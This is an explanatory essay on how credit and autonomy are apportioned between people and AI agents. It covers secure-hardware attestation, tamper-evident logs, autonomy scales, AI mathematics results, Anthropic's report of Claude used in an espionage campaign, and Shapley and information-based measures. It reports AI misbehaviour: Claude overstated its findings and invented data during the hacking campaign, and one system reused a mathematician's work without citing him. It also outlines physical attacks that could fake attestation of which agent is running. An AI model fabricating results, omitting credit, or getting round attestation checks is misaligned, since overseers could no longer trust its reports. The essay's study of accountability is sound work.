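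*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (Suzuki, 2026) uses cryptography instead of secure hardware to prove which neural network is acting. The network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, follow mathematically from the agent's private key, and a public test blockchain checks the match at every step. The agent ran for 2.36 days with two restarts. It has only 416 weights, whereas large language models have billions. The method establishes the agent's identity but not its independence, since the operator can still halt or seize the agent.

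### Attacks on the hardware

All this assumes that the secure hardware works. In 2025 researchers published several physical attacks on it, including one called TEE.fail. Wombatech's *new physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), a copy of an Ars Technica article, traces the weakness to deterministic encryption, in which the same data always produce the same scrambled text. Someone who can observe the memory can recognise repeated values and work out secrets from them. An attacker who obtained the key that signs attestations could falsely certify that a particular program was running.

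Flashbots replied that the researchers had demonstrated TEE.fail on a laboratory copy of one of its systems, and that its actual products were unaffected. That defence is reasonable for servers in a guarded building but much weaker for a claim of autonomy, because the suspect is the operator, who may have the machine at home. The remark about the power plug suggests that TEE_HEE's makers had physical access to the machine. However, the attacks appeared a year after the experiment, and there is no sign that anyone used one on TEE_HEE.

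Moving the machine to a cloud company's data centre would keep the operator away from it, but users would then have to trust the company. As *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* explains, a cloud provider's attestation mainly assures users that the machine is inside the provider's protected building. The hardware may improve. *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be* attributes many of the failures to low demand for strong protection, and notes that Intel dropped a memory safeguard used in an earlier design because it slowed the machine down.

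### Logs and outside auditors

The simplest alternative is for the operator to publish a log of everything the agent read, wrote and did. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) warns that, without attestation, such a log may be a "manipulated reconstruction". A tamper-evident log reduces the problem by including in each entry a fingerprint of the previous one, so that an entry changed later no longer matches its fingerprint. The operator then can't rewrite a published log unnoticed, but can still leave something out when first recording it.

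Grigor and colleagues favour notarised records for agents that use an outside language model. An independent computer, the notary, joins the encrypted connection between the agent and the model's provider. It cannot read the messages, but it signs a record of them, and the operator can later reveal selected parts. This usually takes less than three times as long as an ordinary request and needs no cooperation from the provider. For MJ Rathbun, such records could have shown what the model received before it wrote the attack. But the operator could still have withheld an incriminating exchange, so notarised records are convincing only if outsiders can tell that none are missing.

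An outside auditor could hold the passwords during a run and receive a copy of every message as it arrived. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes a related check for high-risk actions such as prescribing drugs, in which the agent plans freely but cannot act until separate authorities have each confirmed a required condition. An auditor of credit would have a broader job, and could interview the makers, read old drafts of the personality file and ask how many agents they had abandoned.

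For most small projects, an auditor with notarised records would probably reveal more about credit than a TEE would, because two of the five questions concern what happened before launch. However, the makers could lie to the auditor, and the public would have to trust the auditor to be honest. Secure hardware is most useful when an agent holds a lot of money and nobody trusts any one person with the passwords.

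TEE_HEE's goal counts as "human" because its makers built it to run an X account. The number of attempts is unknown. If the hardware was sound and OpenRouter passed on the model's text unchanged, then for the first seven days the actions and the choice among outputs count as "AI", and there were no unreported interventions through the passwords or the program. The number of unreported interventions made through messages to the agent, or after November 5, is unknown.

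## Scales of autonomy and interaction records in AI mathematics

Secure hardware, notarised logs and auditors can supply evidence of what people did during a run, but most readers want a summary. The usual one is a level on a numbered scale of autonomy. AI mathematics is a good place to test such scales because Google DeepMind has published levels for particular results, with records of how they were produced, and a group of mathematicians has tried different rules on human help.

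### From undersea robots to AI agents

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed ten levels of automation while studying remote-controlled undersea robots. At level 1, a human makes and carries out every decision. At level 10, the computer acts by itself and informs the human only if it decides to (Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues, 2026, *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering*). Levels 5 and 6 differ only in how the human consents. At level 5 the computer waits for approval, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless somebody stops it in time.

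A single level of autonomy poorly describes a machine that does one part of a job alone and leaves another part to people. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore divided automation into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting), each with its own level. For example, a storm warning system might gather and analyse data with almost no help while a forecaster decides whether to issue each warning.

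Many scales for AI went back to a single level. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes one that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted from the car industry's levels of driving automation. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) start from the user's role in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. (This is a different Feng from the one at DeepMind.) Their five levels are:

1. The user is an *operator*, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help.
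2. The user is a *collaborator*, who shares the planning and the tasks and can take over at any time.
3. The user is a *consultant*. The agent plans and does the work, and asks for advice and preferences.
4. The user is an *approver*.
5. The user is an *observer*.

The autonomy level is a design decision. A developer could offer the same model with the same tools at any of the five levels, so a very capable agent has a low autonomy level if it must consult its user before every step.

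This scale is more useful for designing a product than for dividing credit afterwards, because it describes how an agent is meant to work, not what happened in a particular run. An approver who rejects nine out of ten proposals shapes the result far more than one who always clicks "yes", but both are using a level 4 agent.

### DeepMind's two axes

Feng and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a scale for finished results in their paper on the Erdős problems. They were worried about exaggeration by mathematicians as well as AI companies. They write that mathematicians now have an incentive to overstate how much AI contributed to their work, because doing so brings publicity.

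The scale has three levels of autonomy. At level H ("primarily human"), people produce the core mathematics and the AI does minor work, such as searching the literature or writing routine proofs. At level C ("human-AI collaboration"), both contribute something essential. At level A ("essentially autonomous"), the AI generates all the core mathematics without essential human intervention.

A separate scale from 0 to 4 rates the significance of the result, regardless of how it was produced. Level 0 would suit a student contest or a doctoral exercise, and level 1 is new but too slight for a research paper. Level 2 covers anything a respectable journal would publish. Level 3 is a major advance of the kind published in the top five general journals, and level 4 is a landmark such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. DeepMind classified its own results as follows.

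| Significance | H | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: negligible novelty | – | – | Erdős problems 652, 654 and 1040 |
| 1: minor novelty | – | – | Erdős problem 1051 |
| 2: publishable | arithmetic volumes; complexity bounds | independence polynomials; generalised problem 1051 | eigenweights |
| 3: major advance | – | – | – |
| 4: landmark | – | – | – |

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, rate at least three results in OpenAI's October release as worthy of a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. By that rating, the two lower rows would no longer be empty.

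Keeping the two axes separate prevents the common mistake of assuming that an open problem was hard because an AI solved it by itself. An AI did solve problem 652 by itself, but the solution was no harder than a student exercise.

The autonomy levels are not always clear-cut. The number theorist Carlo Pagano had already proved a bound that was good enough for the paper on complexity bounds. DeepMind's agent Aletheia then found a better one than any person or other AI system had managed, and the paper includes its argument. Feng and colleagues grade the paper H, on the grounds that the AI's contributions were a minor part and the human authors could have supplied them. The authors could certainly have supplied a bound, but nothing shows that they could have supplied Aletheia's, so another grader might reasonably have chosen C.

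### A worked interaction card

Feng and colleagues also propose a "human-AI interaction card", a short list of who did what, in order, with a link to the raw prompts and outputs. One example card, for work that began with Erdős problem 1051 on infinite series that converge quickly, has five entries.

1. People give Aletheia the problem, in which the series involves products of two neighbouring numbers from a sequence.
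2. Aletheia solves it correctly.
3. People state and prove a version for longer products, and ask for a "meaningful, interesting generalization".
4. Another DeepMind system, Gemini Deep Think, suggests letting each number in the product have its own exponent, and gives some informal reasons why this might work.
5. People relax one of the theorem's conditions so that it covers more cases, write a rigorous proof and find examples showing that the results are the best possible.

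The resulting paper is graded C2. Its card shows that one AI system produced the first part alone, another contributed to the direction of the generalisation, and people did most of the proving. The paper on independence polynomials, which are used to model how gas molecules spread out, is also graded C2, but the work was divided differently, which the grade alone does not show. Aletheia supplied the strategy for the harder result, and two mathematicians turned it into a proof.

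The cards record less about selection. The one for independence polynomials lists the harder question and then Aletheia's outline, as if there had been a single exchange. According to a footnote elsewhere in the paper, other models received the same prompt, and the mathematicians found only Aletheia's answer useful. The card omits that people chose one output from several, which one more line could have recorded.

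### What "no human intervention" means

DeepMind's strongest claim is that nobody intervened in the eigenweights work. The card for that work lists three questions, each about a different family of mathematical objects, and three fully correct answers.

People did a good deal of the work surrounding those answers. The question came from an earlier paper by Tony Feng and two colleagues, who had worked out some cases but not the general rule. An older model had solved one family of cases, which encouraged them to give Aletheia the general problem. Feng also wrote up the result, because the mathematicians involved hold that only humans should be authors. They argue that an author is accountable for everything in a paper, including whether it credits earlier work properly.

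"No human intervention" therefore means that nobody contributed a mathematical idea between the question and the answer. For the Erdős problems, Feng and colleagues allow people to correct minor inaccuracies in a level A result. If an intervention is instead any human input during a run, the eigenweights claim holds if each of the three questions started a new run. If all three belong to one run, the second and third are interventions, although they seem to contain no hint beyond the name of the next case.

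This narrow meaning is reasonable for deciding who deserves credit for the mathematics, but few readers would guess it. DeepMind's announcement, Luong and Mirrokni's *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (2026), describes the eigenweights paper as free of human intervention and the wider project as research "under direction from expert mathematicians". Both descriptions can be true, since choosing the questions is a form of direction.

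### OpenAI's week on First Proof

*First Proof* (2026) introduced the ten problems for the first round of the First Proof challenge, held in February 2026, to test whether AI could solve research-level mathematics "without an expert in the loop". The rules disallowed human mathematical input, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, but the organisers did not enforce them, so compliance depended on the participants.

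OpenAI reported that it had run an internal model with "limited human supervision". Its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts. For some problems, they got feedback from experts and asked the model to expand or clarify parts of its proof. They passed drafts between the model and ChatGPT for checking and formatting, and for some problems they picked the best of a few attempts. The model was still in training, so the version that solved problem 4 was not the one that had solved problems 9 and 10 days earlier. OpenAI thought at least five of its ten proofs were probably correct.

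Other entrants had human help too. Howlett (2026), in *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, reports that several submissions seemed to come from week-long dialogues that mathematicians had checked. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers, asked how anyone could separate the human contribution from the AI's once people were involved. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that the company's method "leaves a lot to be desired".

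Feng and colleagues, who had a competing system, were a little harsh in calling this guidance undisclosed, because OpenAI did list the kinds of help it gave. But the appendix OpenAI added to its proofs contained examples meant to simulate its exchanges with the model, and simulated prompts can't show how much the real ones gave away.

The suggestion to retry a strategy is the hardest part to judge. The strategy came from the model, but a person recognised it as promising, which can be a large part of the work in research. The proof belongs at level A on DeepMind's scale if the model would have returned to the strategy anyway, and at level C if it would not have. Finding out would require rerunning the model without the suggestion.

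### Rounds run by the organisers

For the second round the organisers ran every test themselves, on their own rented servers. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe the autonomy of the systems as "not verified" in the first round and "near-guaranteed" in the second. The main rules were:

- A system had to consist of code that called publicly available models.
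- It received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to answer, with no further interaction.
- It had to log its input, output and reasoning tokens, and the organisers could publish the logs and the code.

They also published what each run cost. There was no limit on spending.

The organisers disclosed small exceptions. They fixed minor formatting errors and reran one problem for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. In a separate, informal round open to everyone, they did not verify autonomy but asked for a complete transcript of each AI conversation and a record of the resources used.

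Nature called the second round the first test to combine research-level problems, material absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. The control over human input was at least as important for apportioning credit.

Thirty expert referees graded answers from four systems without knowing which system had written each one. Seven problems were solved by at least one system, and no system made substantial progress on problem 4. The best system was ProofCouncil, a harness (software that calls a model many times and checks its work) built by a team mainly from ETH Zürich and Aarhus University. It solved seven problems for $3,186, while ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, its main model, solved five on its own for $117.

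This comparison helps divide credit between the model and the people who built the harness. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that crediting one component with a gain requires a baseline that holds the others fixed. ChatGPT alone is an imperfect baseline of this kind. The two extra problems may be due to the harness's design, about 27 times as much spending, the other models the harness called, or luck, since each system had only one run.

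In the third round, in October 2026, ProofCouncil solved nine of ten new problems for $1,888, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36 (First Proof (2026)). *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that, of the other systems, MerLean solved four, Anthropic's Siege solved three, and Humanize, which used a model with downloadable weights, solved none. Again, the systems received no human input during the runs. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) links to all the logs, code and referee reports.

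The organisers also began deducting points for wrong answers, and Siege declined to answer five problems. Jiang and colleagues point out that the penalty makes the score reflect the work of reading a bad proof. They advise against pooling the two rounds because both the problems and the scoring changed.

Even strict rules can leave out credit owed to earlier work, as one problem from the second round shows. Richard Schwartz had adapted problem 2 from his own published theorem about paper Möbius bands. Three systems solved it, all by following the outline of his paper. ProofCouncil reused his terminology and even his labels, in some parts line by line, without citing him. Nobody had intervened, so the solution would count as level A, yet much of the credit belongs to Schwartz. The five questions would not capture this either, since they cover only what people did for this particular result.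 First Proof now scores attribution separately, and in October the referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions.

### What "level 4" means

In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) calls for a single framework to replace several overlapping ones. Ross King led the work on Adam, a robot that chose and carried out its own yeast experiments. His framework has six levels of autonomy, from 0 (an ordinary tool) to 5 (a system that finds important problems and solves them without human intervention). He insists on reporting autonomy separately from capability, generality, scale, reliability, scientific significance and risk. In his framework, important discoveries can come from a system at level 3, and one at level 5 can still turn out results that are trivial or wrong.

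King and DeepMind both separate autonomy from significance, but they define autonomy differently. King's upper levels require the AI to choose questions, while DeepMind's scale does not consider who posed the question. Proving a given statement is one bounded task that people have defined, which is level 1 on King's scale. The eigenweights result would therefore probably rank near the bottom of King's scale, although it is at the top of DeepMind's.

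Several other recent scales cover research, and all of them have a level 4. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) surveys systems that do science, *AutoResearch AI* (2026) sets out targets for automating it, and *ZGCM-1* (2026), written by the developers of a language model, grades the AI that helped them build it.

| Scale | Range | Meaning of level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | 1–5 | the user is an approver |
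| King | 0–5 | the AI runs a research programme in a broad field chosen by people |
| Hasan and colleagues | 0–4 | the AI starts its own tasks and can reorganise the team |
| *Autonomous Research Agents* | 0–4 | the system's results affect its next step |
| *AutoResearch AI* | 0–4 | routine research doesn't depend on people |
| *ZGCM-1* | 1–5 | the AI plans and carries out work towards goals set by people |

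A claim to have reached level 4 means almost nothing without the name of the scale. *AutoResearch AI* treats its level 4 as an aspiration, while *Autonomous Research Agents* assigns its own level 4 to The AI Scientist, a 2024 program whose insights King considers largely incremental.

### Levels compared with the five questions

None of these scales records the number of attempts, and a single level can cover human contributions that may deserve different amounts of credit. King's level 2, for instance, covers systems that need "substantial human selection, information transfer or approval". That could describe a system whose operator only carries files between two programs, which is replaceable work, or one whose operator picks the best of fifty hypotheses and may deserve much of the credit.

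*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* avoids the problem by replacing the level with four questions: who chooses the objective, who chooses the next experiment, who carries it out and deals with failures, and who decides whether the evidence supports the claim. The first three are close to the questions about goals, choices and actions. The fourth is worth asking about any result that needs checking. *ZGCM-1* reaches a similar conclusion from experience. Its developers rated their AI level 4 for running experiments but level 2 for designing the model, and decided that a single level would misdescribe its work as a whole.

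Neighbouring levels are also hard to tell apart. When Hasan and colleagues match their scale to Sheridan and Verplank's, level 6 of the older scale falls under two of their levels. Feng and colleagues treat one of their own results inconsistently. They grade the solution to Erdős problem 935 as A0 in the text, but omit it from their summary table and elsewhere class it as the rediscovery of a published solution.

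The people who assign autonomy levels usually have an interest in the result. DeepMind graded its own work, and the contributors to *ZGCM-1* graded their own AI. *Autonomous Research Agents* at least marks the levels that a system's authors have claimed without an outside check. Anthropic reports levels for its own AI research only as overall shares, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), so outsiders cannot see which tasks the levels describe.

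A coarse autonomy level is much less of a problem when the complete transcript is published, because readers can check the evidence themselves. Anyone who doubts DeepMind's A for the eigenweights paper, for example, can read the prompts and look for hints. However, Feng and colleagues suggest publishing, at a minimum, "the most important raw prompts and outputs", which lets authors decide what is important. Companies often release less. Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI's October release included the prompts for only ten of its proofs.

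Transcripts also take work to check. Harvard FAS reports that the First Proof organisers found the proofs hard to grade. Deciding whether a hint was essential takes similar expertise. A full transcript of one run also gives no information about unpublished runs. First Proof's logs are more convincing because the organisers started every run themselves and would have known about any others.

### Truth Terminal on DeepMind's scale

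Would DeepMind's system work for an agent that makes money? Truth Terminal's endorsement of the GOAT token is a fair test, since its operator has described how it came about. An interaction card for it might read:

1. An anonymous user sends the bot a link to the token.
2. Early buyers coax the bot into discussing it.
3. Andy Ayrey asks the bot several times whether it endorses or condemns the token.
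4. The model writes a number of possible replies, nearly all of them endorsements, as Ayrey recalls.
5. Ayrey approves one.
6. Traders buy the token, and some send the bot gifts.

The card works well, but DeepMind's version needs to cover only two parties, and a card for a money-making agent would also have to include customers, donors and promoters. If the agent worked for months, the card would also become very long. Somebody would have to shorten it, and could leave out embarrassing entries.

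The autonomy level is harder to assign because it depends on what counts as the core content. If the core content is the wording of the post, the level could be A, because the model wrote all of it. If it is the fortune, C is the better grade, because the buyers and Ayrey's approval were essential. This problem is rare in mathematics, where the core content is the proof.

The significance axis does not transfer from mathematics to business. Experts can judge a theorem's significance without knowing who proved it, but a business's profit, the obvious substitute, can depend on who is thought to have earned it. Part of Truth Terminal's fortune came from people who were excited that an AI was getting rich, so the size of the fortune depended on the claim of autonomy that the other axis is supposed to test.

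For the eigenweights result, the goal counts as "human" and the mathematical actions as "AI". The choice among outputs, the number of attempts and the number of unreported interventions are unknown.

For OpenAI's entries in the first round of First Proof, the goal is labelled "human", and the choice among outputs and the actions are labelled "shared". The numbers of attempts and unreported interventions are unknown. In the second and third rounds, the goal is still labelled "human", but the other two are labelled "AI". Each system made one attempt per problem, apart from the disclosed rerun, and the organisers' records show no unreported interventions.

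## An espionage campaign called 80 to 90 percent AI: credit as a percentage

A percentage looks more exact than a numbered level of autonomy. The best-known example comes from November 2025, when Anthropic reported that a hacking group that it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude against roughly 30 companies and government agencies. The group broke into a handful of them. According to Anthropic, Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work.

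According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), people chose the targets and then approved the move from exploring a network to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords to get further, and the final choice of which data to take. In a shorter public summary with the same title, Anthropic estimates that each campaign needed perhaps four to six such decisions.

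### What Anthropic counted

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, repeated the figure to Congress in December 2025. His testimony is in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also cites the figure. Accounts of the figure differ on what it measures.

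| Version | 80 to 90 percent of what? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's full report | "tactical operations" or "tactical work" |
| Anthropic's public summary | the campaign |
| Graham's spoken testimony | work that previously required humans |
| Graham's written testimony | campaign tasks |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | the effort involved in an intrusion |

The word "tactical" excludes choosing targets and giving approval, which Anthropic calls strategic. The later versions omit the word, so the same figure seems to cover those decisions too.

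Anthropic says it inferred the share from the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. It did not publish a count, but its other figures allow a rough check of what the percentage could mean. Claude made thousands of requests at the operation's peak. If each request and each of the six human decisions counted equally, even 2,000 requests would give Claude a 99.7 percent share. Anthropic also gives times for two examples. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. Claude's share of the time was 95 to 97 percent if the longer jobs had the longer reviews, but it gave none of the go-aheads.

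Graham's preliminary estimate that Claude did the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator comes closest to the published range, since ten out of eleven is 91 percent. The range is probably an overall judgement rather than a count of any one thing.

The figure probably also leaves out some human work, because Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people had built the software framework that ran the operation, and that this was the hardest part. The minutes in the two examples do not include that work. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, so the operators had to check its claims. A count of Claude's steps would include the ones that produced false results, but Anthropic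 could not see any checking done outside Claude.

### The security researchers' objections

Most critics complained about missing evidence. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but pointed out that outsiders still didn't know how often people had to intervene, or which tasks AI had sped up compared with standard tools. The researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the techniques were off-the-shelf and that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that help organisations recognise an attack. A security specialist known as djnn, quoted by The Stack, thought that little of the account could be verified. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people in order to get open-source models regulated out of existence. In TechRadar's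 *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group doubted that attackers could get so much more cooperation from the models than everyone else does.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with companies and research labs that have information-sharing agreements with it. He also agreed that the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic", because it still needed a human operator.

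That reply partly answers Beaumont but not Easterly, whose questions are the most relevant to the percentage. The group relied overwhelmingly on existing open-source tools, which Claude operated. If an ordinary script could have run some of those tools in the same order, part of the 80 to 90 percent measures automation that did not depend on AI. LeCun's accusation is about Anthropic's motives, and the figure could be right whatever they were.

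### One project, three percentages

An invented example with less missing information shows how much the percentage depends on the unit. A small firm uses an agent to chase unpaid invoices. The agent performed 95 of the 100 steps in the log. The other five were the owner's approvals, which the agent needed before threatening anyone with legal action. The agent ran for 40 hours. The owner and a programmer also spent 40 hours on the project, nearly all of it setting up the system.

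| Unit | AI | People |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 95% | 5% |
| Hours | 50% | 50% |
| Go-aheads | 0% | 100% |

All three rows are correct. A company selling the agent would presumably quote the first, and the programmer might prefer the second.

Even with a named unit, the percentage can depend on how the units are counted. Writing and sending a reminder can be one step or two. Ten copies of an agent running side by side for four hours can count as four hours of work or forty. Weighting the steps by importance would help, but the percentage would then depend mostly on the choice of weights.

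### The Shapley value

Another approach measures how much worse the result would have been without each contributor, regardless of how much of the work each did. Graham's testimony defines "uplift" in roughly this way, as the benefit people get from using a model compared with attempting the same thing without one.

Suppose a person working alone would produce $10,000 of value, an AI system alone would produce nothing, and the two together produce $100,000. Removing the AI would reduce the result by $90,000, and removing the person would reduce it by $100,000. Crediting each with the full loss from its removal would assign $190,000 of credit for a $100,000 result.

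The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids this double counting. Each contributor's value is the amount that contributor adds on joining the group, averaged over every possible order in which the contributors could join one at a time.

| Order of joining | Human adds | AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Human, then AI | 10 | 90 |
| AI, then human | 100 | 0 |
| Average | 55 | 45 |

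Mathematically, the method is the only rule that always divides exactly the total credit, treats interchangeable contributors equally, gives nothing to a contributor who never adds anything, and produces the same result whether the credit for two projects is divided separately or together.

It can still produce strange results. If neither party achieves anything alone, whoever joins second adds the full 100, so each gets 50, however much work each did. An operator who types "make money" and leaves for a month gets half the credit, and so does one who works beside the agent every day, as long as neither operator nor agent could have earned anything without the other.

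Claude's share also depends on what counts as the achievement. The espionage group could perhaps have broken into the same systems by hiring ten more hackers. If so, and if the achievement is the break-ins, the people alone would score 100, Claude alone 0, and both together 100, which gives the people all the credit. If the achievement is breaking in while paying only one operator's wages, Claude's share is large.

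#### An average operator as the comparison

In the calculation so far, removing the operator leaves nobody in charge. It is often more realistic to assume that somebody else would have taken the job, which is the replaceability test from the TaskRabbit case with numbers added.

The same person still achieves 10 alone and 100 with the AI. Suppose an average operator would also achieve 10 alone, and 80 with the AI. The starting point is what an average operator would achieve without AI, which is 10, so the gain to divide is 90.

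| Order of joining | This operator adds | AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| This operator, then AI | 0 | 90 |
| AI, then this operator | 20 | 70 |
| Average | 10 | 80 |

The operator's credit falls from 55 to 10, although the work has not changed. One could treat the AI the same way. If a rival model would have achieved 95 with the same operator, this model made a difference of only 5.

The right comparison depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know whether the agent would work for other people should compare the operator with an average one. If the operator and the AI's owner are negotiating over the profits, and neither has a substitute, it is more appropriate to compare the operator with having no operator at all.

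The numbers are rarely available, because nobody repeats a month of business without the AI and again with a different operator. The second round of First Proof comes fairly close to providing them. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved five problems alone and seven as the main model in the ProofCouncil harness. If the harness would have solved none without ChatGPT, ChatGPT's Shapley value is six problems and the harness's is one. But the harness also called other models, so it might have solved some problems without ChatGPT.

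### Shares of information

Two other measures use information theory, as does the limit of log₂ *N* bits for an operator who picks one of *N* drafts. Neither measure requires an estimate of what each party could have done alone.

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, start from how surprising a text is. If a model would write text *y* with probability *p*(*y*) when given no prompt, the information in the text is

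*I*(*y*) = −log₂ *p*(*y*).

A prompt *x* usually makes the text less surprising, and its remaining information is *I*(*y*|*x*). The human share is the fraction that the prompt removes:

human share = [*I*(*y*) − *I*(*y*|*x*)] / *I*(*y*).

If a text carries 200 bits without the prompt and 50 bits with it, the prompt accounts for 150 of the 200 bits, so the human share is 75 percent.

To test the measure, the researchers took 2,000 examples each of news articles, poems, and abstracts of papers and patents. Language models wrote new texts from the full original, a summary, the title or, except for poems, just the subject. The measured human share fell when the models received less input and when they wrote longer texts from the same title. Instructions meant to inflate the score, such as telling the model to use rare words, had little or no effect.

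Human annotators then judged which example in each of 1,000 pairs had more human input, and their judgments matched the measure's ranking in 97.4 percent of pairs. The two examples in a pair had to differ by more than 0.1 on the measure's scale from 0 to 1, which excluded the closest cases. The result is good evidence that the measure can rank clearly different cases. It doesn't show that a score of 75 percent means three-quarters of the credit, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that there are no established true values to check the scores against.

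Two of their examples from real chats show the difficulty. One user pasted in a story and asked for it in the second person, which scored 92.86 percent human. Another asked for 50 words about an animal half elephant and half mouse, which scored 16.14 percent. The second user supplied the only unusual idea in the text. The first may have copied the story from someone else or from another chatbot, and the measure would still count it as human input.

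The score also changes with the model's "temperature", a software setting. Raising it makes the model's choices less predictable, so the prompt determines less of the text and the person's share falls, even though the person has done the same work.

The basic measure requires a complete record of what the person typed and access to the model's probabilities or those of a similar model. An extended version needs no prompt and estimates the smallest human contribution that could plausibly have led to the text, but its estimate is sometimes negative. Xie and colleagues caution that human selection and editing may also matter for authorship, and these measures would hardly count Andy Ayrey's choices among Truth Terminal's drafts.

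Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, deal with exactly that kind of work, in which a machine recommends and a person decides. Their measure is

human responsibility = *H*(*Z*|*Y*) / *H*(*Z*).

Here *Z* is the action finally taken, *Y* is everything the machine contributed, and *H* is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. The fraction is the share of uncertainty about the action that remains once *Y* is known. It is 0 if *Y* determines the action and 1 if the action is independent of *Y*.

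Suppose a system recommends "go" half the time and "stop" the other half. An operator who overrules it one time in ten, equally often in each direction, has a responsibility of 47 percent. One who overrules it one time in a hundred has 8 percent, and one who always agrees has none. An operator who tosses a coin instead has 100 percent, because the measure reflects independence from the system, not good judgement.

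Douer and Meyer applied the model to an imagined weapon system in which a person makes the final decision on every target. The person's share of responsibility was often low, since a rational operator mostly follows a machine that is better at recognising targets. They concluded that policies requiring a "human in the loop" can be misleading. Two laboratory experiments in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) gave the model some support. Participants classified items with the help of automated systems, and the model's predictions correlated strongly with both their actual influence and their own estimates of it. The exception was people who were poor at the task and had a much better system. They relied on it too little, and so took on more responsibility than was optimal under the model.

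The theoretical model assumes that the operator is rational and knows how good the machine is, and that the pattern of decisions does not change over time. It also needs enough decisions to estimate the probabilities, and the four to six approvals in one espionage campaign would be far too few. Anthropic has not published how often the operators refused. If they approved nearly everything, their share on this measure would be close to zero, although none of the attacks could have gone ahead without them.

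Douer and Meyer also describe an older measure for single events. It gives a contributor 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would make that contributor's action decisive. If the operator's approval and Claude's work were both necessary, *N* is 0 for each and both score 1. Such scores don't add up to 100 percent, which is arguably an advantage when several contributors were indispensable.

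The two information-based measures assign randomness to opposite parties. Xie and colleagues credit the human with whatever the prompt explains and the AI with the rest, while Douer and Meyer credit the machine with whatever its output explains and the human with the rest. For Truth Terminal, Ayrey would get very little credit under the first measure because he typed so little, but he could get a good deal under the second if his approvals were hard to predict from the drafts.

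### A table of who supplied each idea

Some mathematicians who worked with an AI system have declined to measure credit as a percentage. In *Extremal Chowla Sets and Their Linear Analogues*, Aliabadi, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) studied certain collections of elements from a finite group with help from Google's Co-Scientist system. They mention a possible estimate that "approximately 80%" of the useful content came from the AI, but call such figures necessarily subjective and do not treat them as measurements. Instead, they published a provenance table listing the parts of the paper and what the AI and the people contributed to each. Four of its sixteen rows, simplified, are below.

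| Part of the paper | AI contribution | Human contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Main formula for finite groups | derived it | checked the proof and simplified the presentation |
| Version for field extensions | worked out a definition | judged the analogy meaningful and settled the definition |
| Behaviour for large numbers | suggested directions | supplied or substantially repaired the arguments |
| Numerical plots | none | produced them by computer |

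The table lists separately the contributions that a percentage would combine. It shows that the AI derived the main formula and who repaired the proofs, so readers can decide whether to give more weight to the central idea or to rigour. The table is organised by idea, while DeepMind's interaction cards follow the order of events, so it is easier to use when one idea took several exchanges.

Reducing the table to a percentage again would bring back the old problem. The AI contributed to fifteen of the sixteen rows, or 94 percent, and people contributed to all sixteen.

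Provenance tables also have weaknesses. Aliabadi and colleagues admit that the boundary between AI output, human repair and standard background knowledge is not always sharp, and that people had to interpret the logs. Some of the researchers work for Google, which developed the system. They published only selected excerpts from the logs, so outsiders cannot check every row. The table also doesn't count discarded ideas. The system generated several candidates for each prompt and used a language model to rank them, and a mathematician then rejected incorrect suggestions.

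However, a table is not enough to divide a payment. If an operator and an AI company have agreed to share profits, they need a number, which they can set by contract, as business partners do, without claiming to have measured anything. A percentage is also useful for tracking one clearly defined quantity over time, such as the share of support messages that an agent answers without help.

### People outside the two-way split

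Calling work "80 percent AI" implies that the other 20 percent of the credit belongs to the operator. This leaves out people who never used the system, such as Richard Schwartz, who wrote a paper that three systems followed in First Proof.

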